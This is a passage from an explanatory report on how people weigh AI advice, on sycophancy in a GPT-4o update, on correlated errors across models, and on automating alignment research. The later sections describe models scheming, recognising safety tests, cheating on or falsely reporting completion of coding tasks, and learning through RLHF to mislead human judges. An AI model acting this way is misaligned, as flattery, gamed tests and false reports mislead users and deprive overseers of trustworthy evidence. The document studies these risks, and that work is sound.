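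When the suggested mark was too harsh, teachers who thought it came from a colleague ended up 1.39 points away from the right mark on average, compared with 1.59 for those who thought it came from an algorithm. That is a difference of 0.20 points, or about 14%. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, Goulas and colleagues put the effect of the AI label at 0.30 points, or 22%. When the suggested mark was too generous, the label made no significant difference. The effect of the label on harsh marks seemed strongest among teachers who were younger, had postgraduate degrees or were confident with technology, but the differences between these groups and other teachers are uncertain.

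An extra 0.3 points on a ten-point scale is a modest effect. The errors that teachers left under either label are more worrying. Although the suggested mark was three points off and the list revealed the right one, the teachers' own marks were still wrong by 1.4 to 1.9 points on average. Some of this may have been deliberate, since several teachers commented that they consider illness or a difficult home life when grading. But much of it seems to happen because people stay close to any number suggested to them, whether by a machine or a colleague.

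### Radiologists who gave AI too little weight

Experts can also make the opposite mistake and give good AI advice too little weight. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) paid 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays, sometimes with an AI's estimate of the probability that the patient had a particular condition. They measured accuracy against the combined opinion of five experienced specialists, and found that the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When the radiologists were shown the AI's estimates, they moved their own towards them, but their accuracy did not improve on average.

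To find out why, the researchers compared the radiologists with an ideal reader who combines the evidence correctly. Their model works with odds, the chance that the condition is present divided by the chance that it is absent:

log(final odds) = b × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + d × log(radiologist's own odds)

The strength of the AI's evidence is how many times more likely its output would be if the condition were present than if it were absent. An ideal reader gives full weight to both the AI's evidence (b = 1) and their own initial estimate (d = 1). Agarwal and colleagues estimated that the radiologists' b was 0.26 and their d was 0.88. Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 20% chance of disease, and the AI then provides new evidence that should multiply the odds by ten. An ideal reader would raise the estimate to 71%, while a radiologist with the estimated weights would raise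 it to only 35%.

The radiologists made a second mistake, which partly hid their tendency to give the AI too little weight. They treated the AI's estimate as independent of their own, although both came from the same X-ray, and so they sometimes counted the same evidence twice. Seeing the AI's estimate made them more accurate when it rated a condition as very unlikely, but less accurate when it was uncertain. The researchers conclude that, unless training can correct these mistakes, a hospital would usually do better to give each case to either a radiologist or the AI alone than to a radiologist assisted by the AI.

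Applying this result to chatbots is risky because the AI was an older kind of system, an image classifier that gave a probability without any argument. In an experiment by Jones and colleagues with 420 students, a conversation with the AI changed the answers of 42% of people, while a single line stating the AI's answer changed those of only 17%. Professionals may therefore find a fluent explanation harder to dismiss than a probability.

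### Advice that people liked but did not act on

The most direct evidence against the idea that chatbots easily persuade people comes from an experiment with real money. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, entered people in a lottery for £97 and asked how much they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some with another participant, and some with nobody. The researchers told people which kind of adviser they had.

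People rated the AI as much more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers. But those who consulted the AI chose to give £25.80 on average, compared with £28.30 for those who consulted a person and £30.40 for those who got no advice. None of the differences between these amounts is statistically significant. A preference for AI advice in a questionnaire is therefore weak evidence that people will act on it.

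However, the experiment could not have detected a small effect. By a rough calculation from the published figures, AI advice could have reduced the average donation by as much as £10 or raised it by as much as £1. There was also little reason to expect the two kinds of adviser to lead to different decisions, because when they suggested a sum, it was almost the same, about £36. When asked directly how to split the money, the AI gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 attempts, but in conversation it went along with what people already wanted to do.

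This also explains how the results of Maier and colleagues can be consistent with those of Jones and colleagues. Most people have a view on how much to give away, and no adviser can prove them wrong because the question is about their own values. But a physics puzzle has a correct answer, which people reasonably expect a computer to know. Much of the AI advice that could contribute to a catastrophe is closer to the puzzle, because it concerns facts that the user cannot easily establish.

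### Warnings, delayed advice and advisers that sometimes abstain

The easiest remedy is a warning. In three experiments reported in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) asked people to imagine they were doctors testing tissue samples for an invented disease. Each sample contained dark and light cells, and the diagnosis depended on which color was more common. An AI labeled 60 samples, getting 50 right and the other ten, which all had the same mixture of colors, wrong.

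In the first experiment, students who had read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong misclassified 13% of those ten samples. Students who had read that 80% of the recommendations were correct misclassified 20%, and those who had no information misclassified 29%. Only the difference between 13% and 29% was statistically significant, and only in the second half of the task. In the second experiment, a general warning that AI can be biased and make mistakes reduced these errors from about 30% to 17%. After the AI was switched off, people who had received no warning still made its mistake 28% of the time, twice as often as those who had been warned. Doctors who used Practice Fusion's software may likewise have kept a habit after the alerts disappeared.

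The warning did not make up for the bad advice. In the third experiment, Vicente and Matute added people who classified the samples without any AI, and they made fewer errors than people who had the AI, even those who had been warned. The warnings did not seem to make people reject the AI's correct labels, but this task could hardly have shown that effect. Anyone could see which color was more common, so a person who ignored a correct label would usually reach the same answer. A warning could do more harm where people need the advice, as with the radiologists, who were already giving too little weight to an AI that was better than most of them.

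Another remedy might be to delay the advice until people have reached their own conclusion. Agarwal and colleagues had 35 of their radiologists read every X-ray unaided before seeing the AI's estimate, and found no evidence that this order affected the quality of their diagnoses. This is only weak evidence against delay, because they chose the order to check their other results, not to test a remedy. But the students in the chatbot experiments also gave an answer before hearing from the adviser, and a great many abandoned it. Those experiments had no group that heard the advice first, so delay may still help a little.

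AI developers can also build an adviser that declines to answer when it is unsure, but this removes some good advice along with the bad. Suppose an AI answers 100 questions and gets ten wrong. If it declines to answer the 20 it is least sure of, and six of those would have been wrong, its error rate falls from 10% to 5%. But its users also lose 14 correct answers and have to handle the hardest questions without its help.

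Users may also respond differently to an AI that sometimes gives no advice. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026), 455 people made eight decisions about matters such as credit cards and retirement savings. Some received AI advice on every decision. The others saw "No advice available" on two of them, after the researchers had explained that the AI would give advice only when it was likely to help. Everyone received advice on the last two decisions.

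Among people who considered themselves knowledgeable about money, 53% accepted this advice if the AI had sometimes abstained, compared with 38% if it had not. The researchers think that abstaining spared these people the effort of repeatedly weighing the AI's view against their own. Among everyone else, acceptance fell from 73% to 68%, although that drop could be due to chance. Because this second group was about three times as large, the two changes almost cancel out overall.

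All the advice in this experiment was correct, and Wolczynski and colleagues chose at random the two times the AI abstained. Each abstention therefore withheld good advice, so the results cannot show whether abstaining helps people catch bad advice. Abstaining might even make people miss more of it. If knowledgeable users become more willing to accept the advice the AI does give, they will also accept more of its confident mistakes.

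### Are people checking less than they used to?

These experiments show that the norm of checking AI advice is weak, but they can't show that it is getting weaker, because none of them gave the same task to similar people at different times.

Results were mixed on how people's reliance on AI advice changed within a single session. In the first tissue-sample experiment, students who knew nothing about the AI's accuracy copied its mistake more often as the task went on, but the second experiment showed no clear change. People who discussed puzzles with an AI and got no feedback relied on it heavily at the start and showed no steady change after that. In the financial decisions, self-described experts who received advice every time became less willing to accept it. These changes happened within minutes, whereas a professional norm would erode over months or years.

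Surveys of how many people use AI also cannot show whether people notice wrong advice, because someone can use it daily and check everything. Of the Greek teachers, 48% said they used AI tools at least once a week to prepare lessons, and 26% had never tried them. On average, they were slightly unwilling to let AI do their grading. Goulas and colleagues asked these questions only once and decline to draw conclusions about how attitudes are changing.

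People also failed to check machines before chatbots existed, as the pilots who shut down the wrong engine in the 1992 simulator study showed. So if deference to AI is new in kind, the reason must be something other than individuals' readiness to follow a machine. However, the recent experiments provide limited evidence about shared norms of checking, because nearly all the participants worked alone, with no colleague or superior to insist on a second look. An organization could test whether its own norm was eroding by inserting a few known errors into its AI system's output every few months and recording how many its staff caught.

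## One adviser for many people: a faulty ChatGPT update and the mistakes AI models share

The participants in those experiments made their mistakes one at a time. Outside the laboratory, hundreds of millions of people consult the same few AI models, so a fault in one model can mislead many of them in the same week. In April 2025, OpenAI introduced such a fault when it updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, or more inclined to tell users what they wanted to hear.

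OpenAI published two accounts of what went wrong. In the fuller one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company admits that the new version validated people's doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, as well as flattering them. VentureBeat (2025) describes widespread reports that the model supported delusions.

### What changed in training

OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The signals cover such things as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also made changes involving the model's memory of users and fresher data.

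Each change had looked like an improvement on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, because users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. In its earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, which VentureBeat dates to April 29, OpenAI says it focused too much on short-term feedback.

Nobody at OpenAI appears to have wanted this result. Fortune (2025) quotes Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, pointing out that OpenAI's written rules for its models include a section against sycophancy. The flattery was an approval-selected error, because training on users' approval favored answers that pleased them, including some that were bad for them.

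### Why the tests missed it, and how fast OpenAI withdrew it

Before the release, OpenAI ran automated tests of the model's abilities and behavior, and the results generally looked good. None of the tests it used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the update to a small share of users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's. Those users seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt "slightly off", but OpenAI relied on the favorable results and released the update.

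The A/B test was a poor check because it measured whether users liked the update, and training had caused the fault by rewarding answers that users liked. The expert testers were more independent and closer to the truth.

OpenAI began the release on Thursday, April 24, and finished it the next day. By Sunday, early usage and internal signals had made the problem clear, and late that night the company changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted about five days, whereas Practice Fusion's opioid alerts ran for almost three years. Central control let OpenAI spread the fault to everyone within two days, but it also let the company recall the update completely without users having to do anything. A company that lets people download its models cannot recall them this way.

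OpenAI withdrew the update quickly, partly because anyone could recognize gushing praise in a single reply and many people complained in public. If the update had instead made the model slightly worse at judging whether two medicines are safe together, few users would have noticed, and OpenAI might have taken far longer to find out. Restoring the old model could not undo decisions that people had already made on the faulty version's advice.

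ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time. By September 2026 it had 1.2 billion, according to OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (Faisal, 2026) gives the same figure for early December. After the faulty update, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to treat bad behavior as a reason to block one. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early.

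### Does flattering advice lead to worse decisions?

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, tested this with 1,500 people and 30 kinds of decision, including choosing investments, forecasting the stock market and sharing money with a stranger. Each person made ten of these decisions. After reading about a decision, participants said which way they were leaning. Some then discussed it with an ordinary AI chatbot and some with a version the researchers had instructed to be more sycophantic, while others did not discuss it.

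Even the ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it. Yet it brought people with opposite leanings closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations compared with people who had no chat. Most of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed had expected such advice to drive them further apart. On tasks with a correct answer, the ordinary chatbot also improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations. The more sycophantic version brought people together less, but it did not drive them significantly further apart than having no advice.

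On average, the flattering advice did not make decisions worse, and it slightly improved the ones that the researchers could mark as right or wrong. Conlon and Schwardmann think this is because the chatbot still provided useful facts and counterarguments, while users allowed for the flattery they expected. If so, flattery distorts decisions most when there is more of it than users expect. The GPT-4o update increased the flattery within days, and OpenAI had not announced this beforehand, so people who had learned how far to discount ChatGPT's praise would suddenly have discounted it too little.

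The participants also found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable, whereas OpenAI's test users had liked the faulty update. The chatbot and the update may have differed in how much they flattered people. The ratings also measured different things, since a thumbs-up can be a reaction to one pleasing reply, while the participants were looking back on help with a decision. Conlon and Schwardmann also sent standard opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies and found no trend towards greater sycophancy over time. This is some evidence against the idea that competition for users will make models steadily more sycophantic.

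Serious harm can still be too rare to show up in an average. If flattery led one user in 10,000 to a disastrous decision, an experiment with 1,500 people would probably miss it, but among 1.2 billion users it would happen to 120,000. The tasks were also mostly standard economic problems, unlike the personal crises that caused most alarm in April 2025. And if advice brings people on opposite sides closer together, their errors may become more alike when the advice is wrong.

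### Is another model a second opinion?

A cautious user could ask a rival company's model the same question, but the two models may make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice exam questions. For each pair of models, they counted how often both chose the same wrong answer on the questions that both got wrong.

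In a set of 14,042 four-option questions answered by 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they had picked at random among the three wrong options, they would have matched a third of the time. In another set, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the rate was 42%, compared with about 13% for random picks.

Random picking is a low baseline, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Suppose the three wrong options attract 60%, 30% and 10% of all mistakes. Two models with nothing else in common would then match 46% of the time when both are wrong (0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01). Some of the overlap may therefore come from the questions rather than from similarities in how companies build their models. Either way, a second model that gives the same wrong answer doesn't warn the user of the mistake.

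Models matched more often if they came from the same company, had the same architecture, were similar in size, or were more accurate. Kim and colleagues estimate that two models from different companies, each one standard deviation more accurate than average, would give the same wrong answer to about 74% of the questions they both got wrong. For one Google model and one from a company called Writer, the figure was 99.87%, although the researchers knew of no published connection between the two. Someone who consulted both would have had no way of knowing that the second answer added so little.

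The 60% figure does not mean that a second model misses 60% of the first model's mistakes, because the second is often right where the first is wrong. The example below shows what a user gains from asking both models when each gets 10% of four-option questions wrong. The middle column assumes a correlation of 0.4 between their errors, which is close to some recent measurements.

| | Independent errors | Errors correlated at 0.4, and 60% of shared errors match | Identical answers |
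|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the first model's mistakes that the second repeats | 3% | 28% | 100% |
| Share of answers they agree on that are wrong | 0.4% | 3% | 10% |

With correlated errors, an answer is still more reliable when the two models agree, since 3% of agreed answers are wrong compared with 10% of one model's answers. But a user who assumed the models were independent would expect only 0.4% of agreed answers to be wrong, about an eighth of the actual rate.

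### Measuring overlap fairly

Simply counting how often two models agree makes accurate models look more alike than they are, because they agree whenever both are right. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), by Goel and colleagues, corrects for this with a measure called CAPA, short for chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

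The expected agreement is what two models of the same accuracy would reach if their errors were unrelated. If the models are right on shares a and b of the questions, and each question has k options, it is

ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)/(k − 1).

The first part covers questions that both get right, and the second covers those on which both happen to choose the same wrong option. A CAPA of 0 means the models agree no more often than they would if their errors were unrelated, and 1 means they always agree. In the middle column of the table, the models agree on 87.4% of questions, against an expected 81.3%, so their CAPA is about 0.32.

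This simplified version uses only each model's chosen answer. The full measure uses the probability each model gives to every option, so it can also detect when two models split their probability between the same two answers. With this correction, Goel and colleagues also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

### What newer measurements found

Recent studies mostly find that leading models from competing companies share many errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), models judged which of two AI-written answers was better. The errors of leading models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between Google's Gemini models. Using models from different companies therefore did not make errors more independent on this task.

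Changing to a weaker kind of model did provide more independence. The correlation between leading models and open-weight ones, which anyone can download, was only 0.07. But the open-weight models were also less accurate, so their independence didn't improve the result. A panel that mixed both kinds scored 91.5%, compared with 93.3% for a panel of GPT, Claude and Grok models.

*Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports the clearest contrary result. Across 62 tasks, the errors of Claude and Gemini, the two best models tested, had a correlation of only 0.12, while a group of weaker models averaged 0.90. This reverses the usual finding that better models make more similar errors. However, with only 62 tasks, the true correlation between Claude's and Gemini's errors could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.1 to nearly 0.4.

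Forecasting seems to produce more overlap. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini estimated the probability of 568 events, and their errors correlated at 0.74 to 0.82. Some of this correlation is unavoidable. If an event with a 10% chance happens, every sensible forecaster's estimate will turn out too low, even if they all reasoned separately.

Low correlation between models' errors also does not guarantee a useful second opinion. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) had 15 open-weight models judge whether claims were true, and read some of their verdicts from the models' internal activity. With one method of reading that activity, the error correlation was 0.36 for pairs of models from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. Yet the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly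 lower for pairs from different families (8.9%, compared with 9.8%), and with another method of reading the verdicts it was slightly higher.

Inaccurate models often accept the same false claim by coincidence. If two models each accept 20% of false claims, both will accept 4% of them even when their errors are independent. A user choosing a second model may therefore gain more from a more accurate one than from one whose mistakes are slightly less similar to the first model's.

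### When every model is wrong

Asking many models does not fully solve the problem, because they can all be wrong on the same question. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All 67 were wrong on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or about 5%, so no method of choosing among their answers could have found the right one for those problems.

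This was more than twice what Chen predicted from the correlations between pairs of models. Pairwise correlations can miss a cause that makes all the models fail together. Chen compares this with a known problem in pricing CDOs, the mortgage products whose ratings relied on a shared mistake about joint defaults. With so few problems, the exact size of the gap is uncertain, and some of the 17 may have had faulty answer keys.

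The format of the questions also mattered. The models were almost never all wrong on the same multiple-choice science question, but when Chen asked the same questions without options, they were all wrong on 12.7%. When 67 models take a multiple-choice test, at least one is likely to pick the right option by luck. People who ask for advice do not usually list options, so multiple-choice tests may understate how often every model would give them a wrong answer.

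Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how much independent information a panel of AI models provides. Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences related to each other, for example whether one contradicted the other. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391. If k is the number of models and r is that correlation, the number of effectively independent votes is

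k / [1 + (k − 1)r] = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = about 2.2.

The bracketed term widens the spread of errors when many people share a mistake. As k grows, the result approaches 1/r, so even an unlimited number of models with this correlation would be worth fewer than 2.6 independent votes. When all nine models agreed, they were right 91% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right more than 99.9% of the time. The best single model did about as well as the whole panel.

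Kohli's figures for people are higher, at 4.0 to 5.8 votes across three sets of questions. But Kohli took the majority opinion of 100 people as the correct answer, so a mistake that most people share counts as correct. This makes human errors look more independent than they are, so the comparison is weak evidence that a panel of people would do better.

### People with several AI advisers

How people use a second opinion also matters. In *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026), 348 people made predictions about strangers, such as whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants made an initial prediction, received advice and then decided. One part of the experiment varied the number of advisers, giving participants one, three or five. The advisers were simple programs called decision trees, each right 70% of the time, and an AI model put their reasons into words.

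People with three advisers were more accurate than people with one, but five were no better than three. If the advisers' errors had been independent, following the majority would have been right 78% of the time with three and 84% with five. The advisers had learned from the same data, which may have limited the benefit, but participants also relied on them too much when nearly all of them agreed. A single dissenting adviser reduced the pressure to conform, while widespread disagreement confused people.

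Chatbots could make conformity a bigger problem. Unanimous advice is the most persuasive, but it is weaker evidence than it seems if the advisers make the same errors. Showing people one well-argued dissent might help more than adding another adviser that agrees. Tsuchiya and Baba did not test this with rival chatbots, and their decision trees could not argue for a wrong answer in conversation.

### Why firms may choose the same algorithm anyway

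Kleinberg and Raghavan's 2021 theory of algorithmic monoculture explains why organizations may not seek out different advisers even if shared errors are harmful. In their model, firms hire from the same pool of applicants, and each firm chooses to rank them with its own recruiter or with an algorithm that its competitors can also use.

In a simplified example, two firms each want to hire one of three applicants, one of whom is outstanding, and chance decides which firm chooses first. A recruiter ranks the outstanding applicant first 50% of the time, second 25% and third 25%. An algorithm ranks her first 70% of the time, second 5% and third 25%, so it is clearly more accurate.

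One of the firms hires her 81% of the time if both use their own recruiters, who judge independently, but 75% of the time if both use the algorithm. When the algorithm ranks her too low for the first firm to hire her, the second firm gets the same ranking, whereas a second recruiter would assess her anew.

Yet neither firm has a reason to give up the algorithm. If its rival uses the algorithm, a firm has a 37.5% chance of hiring her with the algorithm and a 34.4% chance with its own recruiter. If its rival uses a recruiter, the algorithm's advantage is even greater. So both choose the algorithm, although each would have a 40.6% chance if both kept their recruiters.

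This result depends on the numbers chosen. If the algorithm put her first 90% of the time, the two firms together would do better with it. Kim and colleagues tested the trade-off by simulating a job market with real résumés. When every firm used the same AI model, the best applicants were less likely to find jobs than when firms used different models. But firms did best with the latest models from several companies, because these were more accurate than a random selection of models, although they shared more errors. Applicants who found jobs were more likely to get one they wanted when all firms used the same model.

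Shared models also made it harder for rejected applicants to get an interview elsewhere. If 20 firms each interviewed a random quarter of applicants, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When the firms ranked applicants with a mix of AI models, about 20% got none. Some of these applicants may have been unsuitable for the job, but a person whom one model wrongly rejected could not count on a different result at the next firm.

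### Breadth, speed and rival suppliers

AI models are used in more fields than earlier shared tools. A faulty credit rating misled people about bonds, and Practice Fusion's alerts affected what doctors prescribed. By contrast, the ordinary chatbot in Conlon and Schwardmann's study was more agreeable than disagreeable in all 30 kinds of decision. Changing a general trait like agreeableness can affect medical, financial and personal advice at once.

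A fault that affects many kinds of decisions is harder to trace, though not necessarily more damaging, because one person's bad investment does not usually make another person's medical decision more harmful. A doctor might see a few odd medical decisions and a bank a few odd loan applications, with no reason to connect them. The company that runs the model is best placed to see the pattern, so outsiders depend heavily on its monitoring and its willingness to report what it finds.

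Shared mistakes can also spread faster than before. The mistake in mortgage ratings spread over several years, and Fujitsu took more than two years to install Horizon in every branch, while OpenAI changed the advice of a tool with 500 million weekly users in two days. Staged releases would restore some of the time to catch a mistake before it reaches everyone, but only if the company looks for the right problem in the first group of users, which OpenAI's A/B test did not do.

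Competing suppliers made the same mistakes before AI, as the rating agencies did before 2008. With AI, outsiders can at least measure the overlap in advance by giving rival models thousands of questions with known answers, whereas buyers of mortgage bonds had no comparable test. Kim and colleagues recommend that public rankings of AI models report how similar the models' errors are as well as how accurate the models are.

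Such measurements are harder when nobody knows the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues partly solve this by asking two models about a claim and its opposite. If both models accept "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" and also "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two", they must share an error, and the tester doesn't need to know which statement is true. But if both accept only the second statement, they are consistently wrong and pass the test just as two correct models would.

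## AI-written safety research and the limits of human checking

Researchers can check an AI model's exam answers against an answer key, but they have no key for whether the next model is safe to release. Even so, a leading proposal is to have AI systems do a growing share of the research on that question, and eventually most of it.

### The plan and how it could fail

Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, describe the plan as a chain. Researchers first confirm that an AI agent is not scheming. Many copies of the agent then work with people to make its successor safe, and together they estimate the probability that the successor is scheming. If the estimate is low enough, the company deploys the successor, which joins the research on the next model.

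The division of labor changes over time. At first, people choose the questions and weigh the evidence, while agents write code and run experiments. Later, the agents propose research directions, invent their own measures of success and write the safety assessments. People then act more like a research funder, judging results and deciding what to pay for. The hope is to reach superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, in steps small enough that each model can handle the next.

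The main reason to use AI for safety research is speed. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith (2025) worries that AI will greatly accelerate work on more capable models while safety research still depends on a few slow humans. He proposes aiming first for AI that can safely do alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. That should be no harder than aligning a superintelligence directly, and such an AI could then help with the remaining alignment work.

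A wrong conclusion anywhere in the chain could be catastrophic, because the company would then rely on a dangerous model to help judge the models after it. The chance of at least one mistake also grows with each assessment. If each assessment has a 95% chance of being right, and mistakes are independent, the chance that ten in a row are right is only about 60%.

The plan could also fail in a way that people notice. If the agents report that they found no way to make the successor safe, the company can keep it switched off. Bowkis and colleagues set this case aside, along with sabotage by scheming agents, to focus on research that is wrong but convincing.

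### Questions that people judge badly

Bowkis and colleagues start their argument by distinguishing crisp tasks from fuzzy ones. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem, has a result experts can verify and agree on. A fuzzy task has no clear criteria for success. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge. For example, anyone can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, even if it is hard to specify how. People make systematic errors in judging other fuzzy tasks, and Bowkis and colleagues think alignment research contains many of these.

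Researchers cannot put a powerful model in a position to do serious harm and see whether it does. They have to use substitutes, such as tests of honesty, readings of the model's internal activity, and experiments on weaker models. Someone then has to judge how much these results reveal about the powerful model.

Human scientists also make bad judgments of this kind. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed, without good evidence, that light waves travelled through a substance called the luminiferous aether. They gave up the idea only after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905. Physics recovered because physicists could keep testing the idea, and believing it for a few more decades endangered nobody, but an AI company may not be able to recover from even one such mistake.

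If agents learn from human judgments that are systematically wrong, the agents' studies will contain errors that the same people overlook. Current models already make errors on hard tasks, though these errors are often obvious. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished 29% of the time.

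### How ten correct studies can support a wrong conclusion

A safety assessment can be wrong even if every study behind it is right. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give evidence that the next model is not scheming. All ten assume the same theory of how AI agents behave, so anyone who treats them as independent will be far too confident.

Suppose that, before any research, the next model has a 20% chance of scheming. Each of the ten papers reports a test that a safe model always passes and a scheming model passes half the time. If the tests are independent and the model passes all ten, the chance that it is scheming falls to about 1 in 4,100.

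Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the tests share a flaw, such as a clue that lets a scheming model recognize them as tests and behave well. The chance that the model is scheming is then about 1 in 41, a hundred times as high. Ten more papers with the same possible flaw would hardly change that chance, even though each would report its result correctly.

Treating AI safety studies as independent when their errors are linked would be much the same mistake that the builders of collateralized debt obligations (CDOs) made with mortgages. Some links between studies are easy to see, as when two papers use the same technique, but others are hidden. The links can also change suddenly. If a new model learns to do something that many earlier papers assumed was impossible, all those papers become unreliable at once. Relying on a few key studies would make the links easier to follow, but if an AI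 agent picks the studies, people have to trust its choice.

### Are AI's research errors harder to catch than people's?

Human research has all these problems too, but Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why errors could be harder to catch in AI-written research. Some of these reasons have a longer history than others.

AI agents can produce far more research than people can read carefully. This problem predates AI, since buyers of mortgage bonds also had more to read than they could manage. Reviewers can check a random sample, but this reveals only the errors they can recognize.

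A large volume of papers can also change how people review. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a model in which authors choose between exploring a question and writing whatever reviewers are likely to accept, and reviewers choose between careful checking and shortcuts. Writing for acceptance gives authors an advantage of α + βy over exploring, where y is the share of reviews that use shortcuts. Using shortcuts gives reviewers an advantage of γ + κx over careful checking, where x is the share of authors writing for acceptance.

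If α = −2 and β = 5, for example, authors gain by writing for acceptance once more than 40% of reviews use shortcuts. If γ = −3 and κ = 5, reviewers gain by using shortcuts once more than 60% of authors write for acceptance. When both shares are above these levels, each habit encourages the other and both spread, but when both are below, careful work spreads. A temporary surge of low-effort papers could therefore do lasting damage. The model shows how this could happen, but its numbers are only illustrative, so it doesn't estimate how likely it is.

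Bowkis and colleagues also expect studies written by AI to share more mistakes than studies written by humans, because copies of a model have the same training. The rating agencies shared mistakes too, and human reviewers share biases. Using models from rival companies only partly solves the problem, because their errors overlap.

AI agents may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. For instance, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model being tested that it is in a test. Machines have always made mistakes that people wouldn't, and some are obvious, like the false missile counts of June 1980, but a file name like this can go unnoticed in otherwise competent work. Reviewers can add such a mistake to a checklist once they know about it, so the old remedies still work, but more slowly.

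Arguments that no human can follow would be a bigger change. People often accept results they don't understand, but they can usually find an expert who does. If the argument for a model's safety depends on concepts no expert can grasp, neither an audit nor a second human opinion will expose a mistake in it. This is the best candidate for a difference of kind among the five reasons, but also the most speculative, because it concerns arguments about superintelligence that nobody has yet produced.

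The remaining reason is that training rewards AI agents for work that people approve of. Human scientists also need reviewers' approval to publish and get jobs. Liu and colleagues cite earlier research showing that this can spread weak methods even when nobody cheats. Bowkis and colleagues think the pressure on AI is stronger, and it may leave errors that reviewers are especially likely to miss.

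### Fewer rejections, more errors

Suppose agents produce 1,000 studies, of which 100 are flawed. Half of the flawed studies have obvious flaws, which reviewers catch 90% of the time, and half have subtle flaws, which they catch 10% of the time. Reviewers reject 45 studies with obvious flaws and 5 with subtle ones, so 50 flawed studies pass. The table compares this result with two possible effects of training the agents on reviewers' approval.

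| | Obvious flaws | Subtle flaws | Flawed studies rejected | Flawed studies that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Training replaces obvious flaws with subtle ones | 0 | 100 | 10 | 90 |
| Training removes obvious flaws and adds no subtle ones | 0 | 50 | 5 | 45 |

In the middle row, the agents make as many errors as before, but 90 get through instead of 50. In the bottom row, training halves the number of errors but reduces the number that get through by only five. Rejections fall sharply in both cases, so a company that judged its agents by their rejection rate would think they had improved enormously.

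Training on approval therefore does harm only if it adds subtle errors as well as removing obvious ones. With these catch rates, it does harm once more than about 55 of the 1,000 studies have subtle flaws. More reviewers would help, but even if ten reviewers each had an independent 10% chance of catching a subtle flaw, about 35 of the 100 flawed studies in the middle row would still pass.

*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) suggests testing reviewers by planting known errors, such as a sign error or an unsuitable statistical test, but warns that this measures only how well they catch those kinds of errors. If the planted errors were all obvious, reviewers could score 90% while missing nine in ten of the errors that remained. The paper also points out that as automated checking improves, people have less reason to maintain their own skill at checking research.

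### Does training on approval make errors more convincing?

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with small language models in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. RLHF is reinforcement learning in which the reward comes from human feedback. Because human ratings are expensive, developers usually train a second program, called a reward model, to imitate them.

The researchers trained one model to answer questions about long stories and another to write short programs. They had people judge answers each model gave before and after this training. Thirty-five experienced readers judged the story answers, with three minutes per question. Ten engineering and computer science students judged the programs, with ten minutes per program, and could run tests. The table shows how often people accepted a wrong answer, counting only questions that the model got wrong both before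 and after training.

| Task | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|
| Story questions, with a reward model built for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions, with a general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% |

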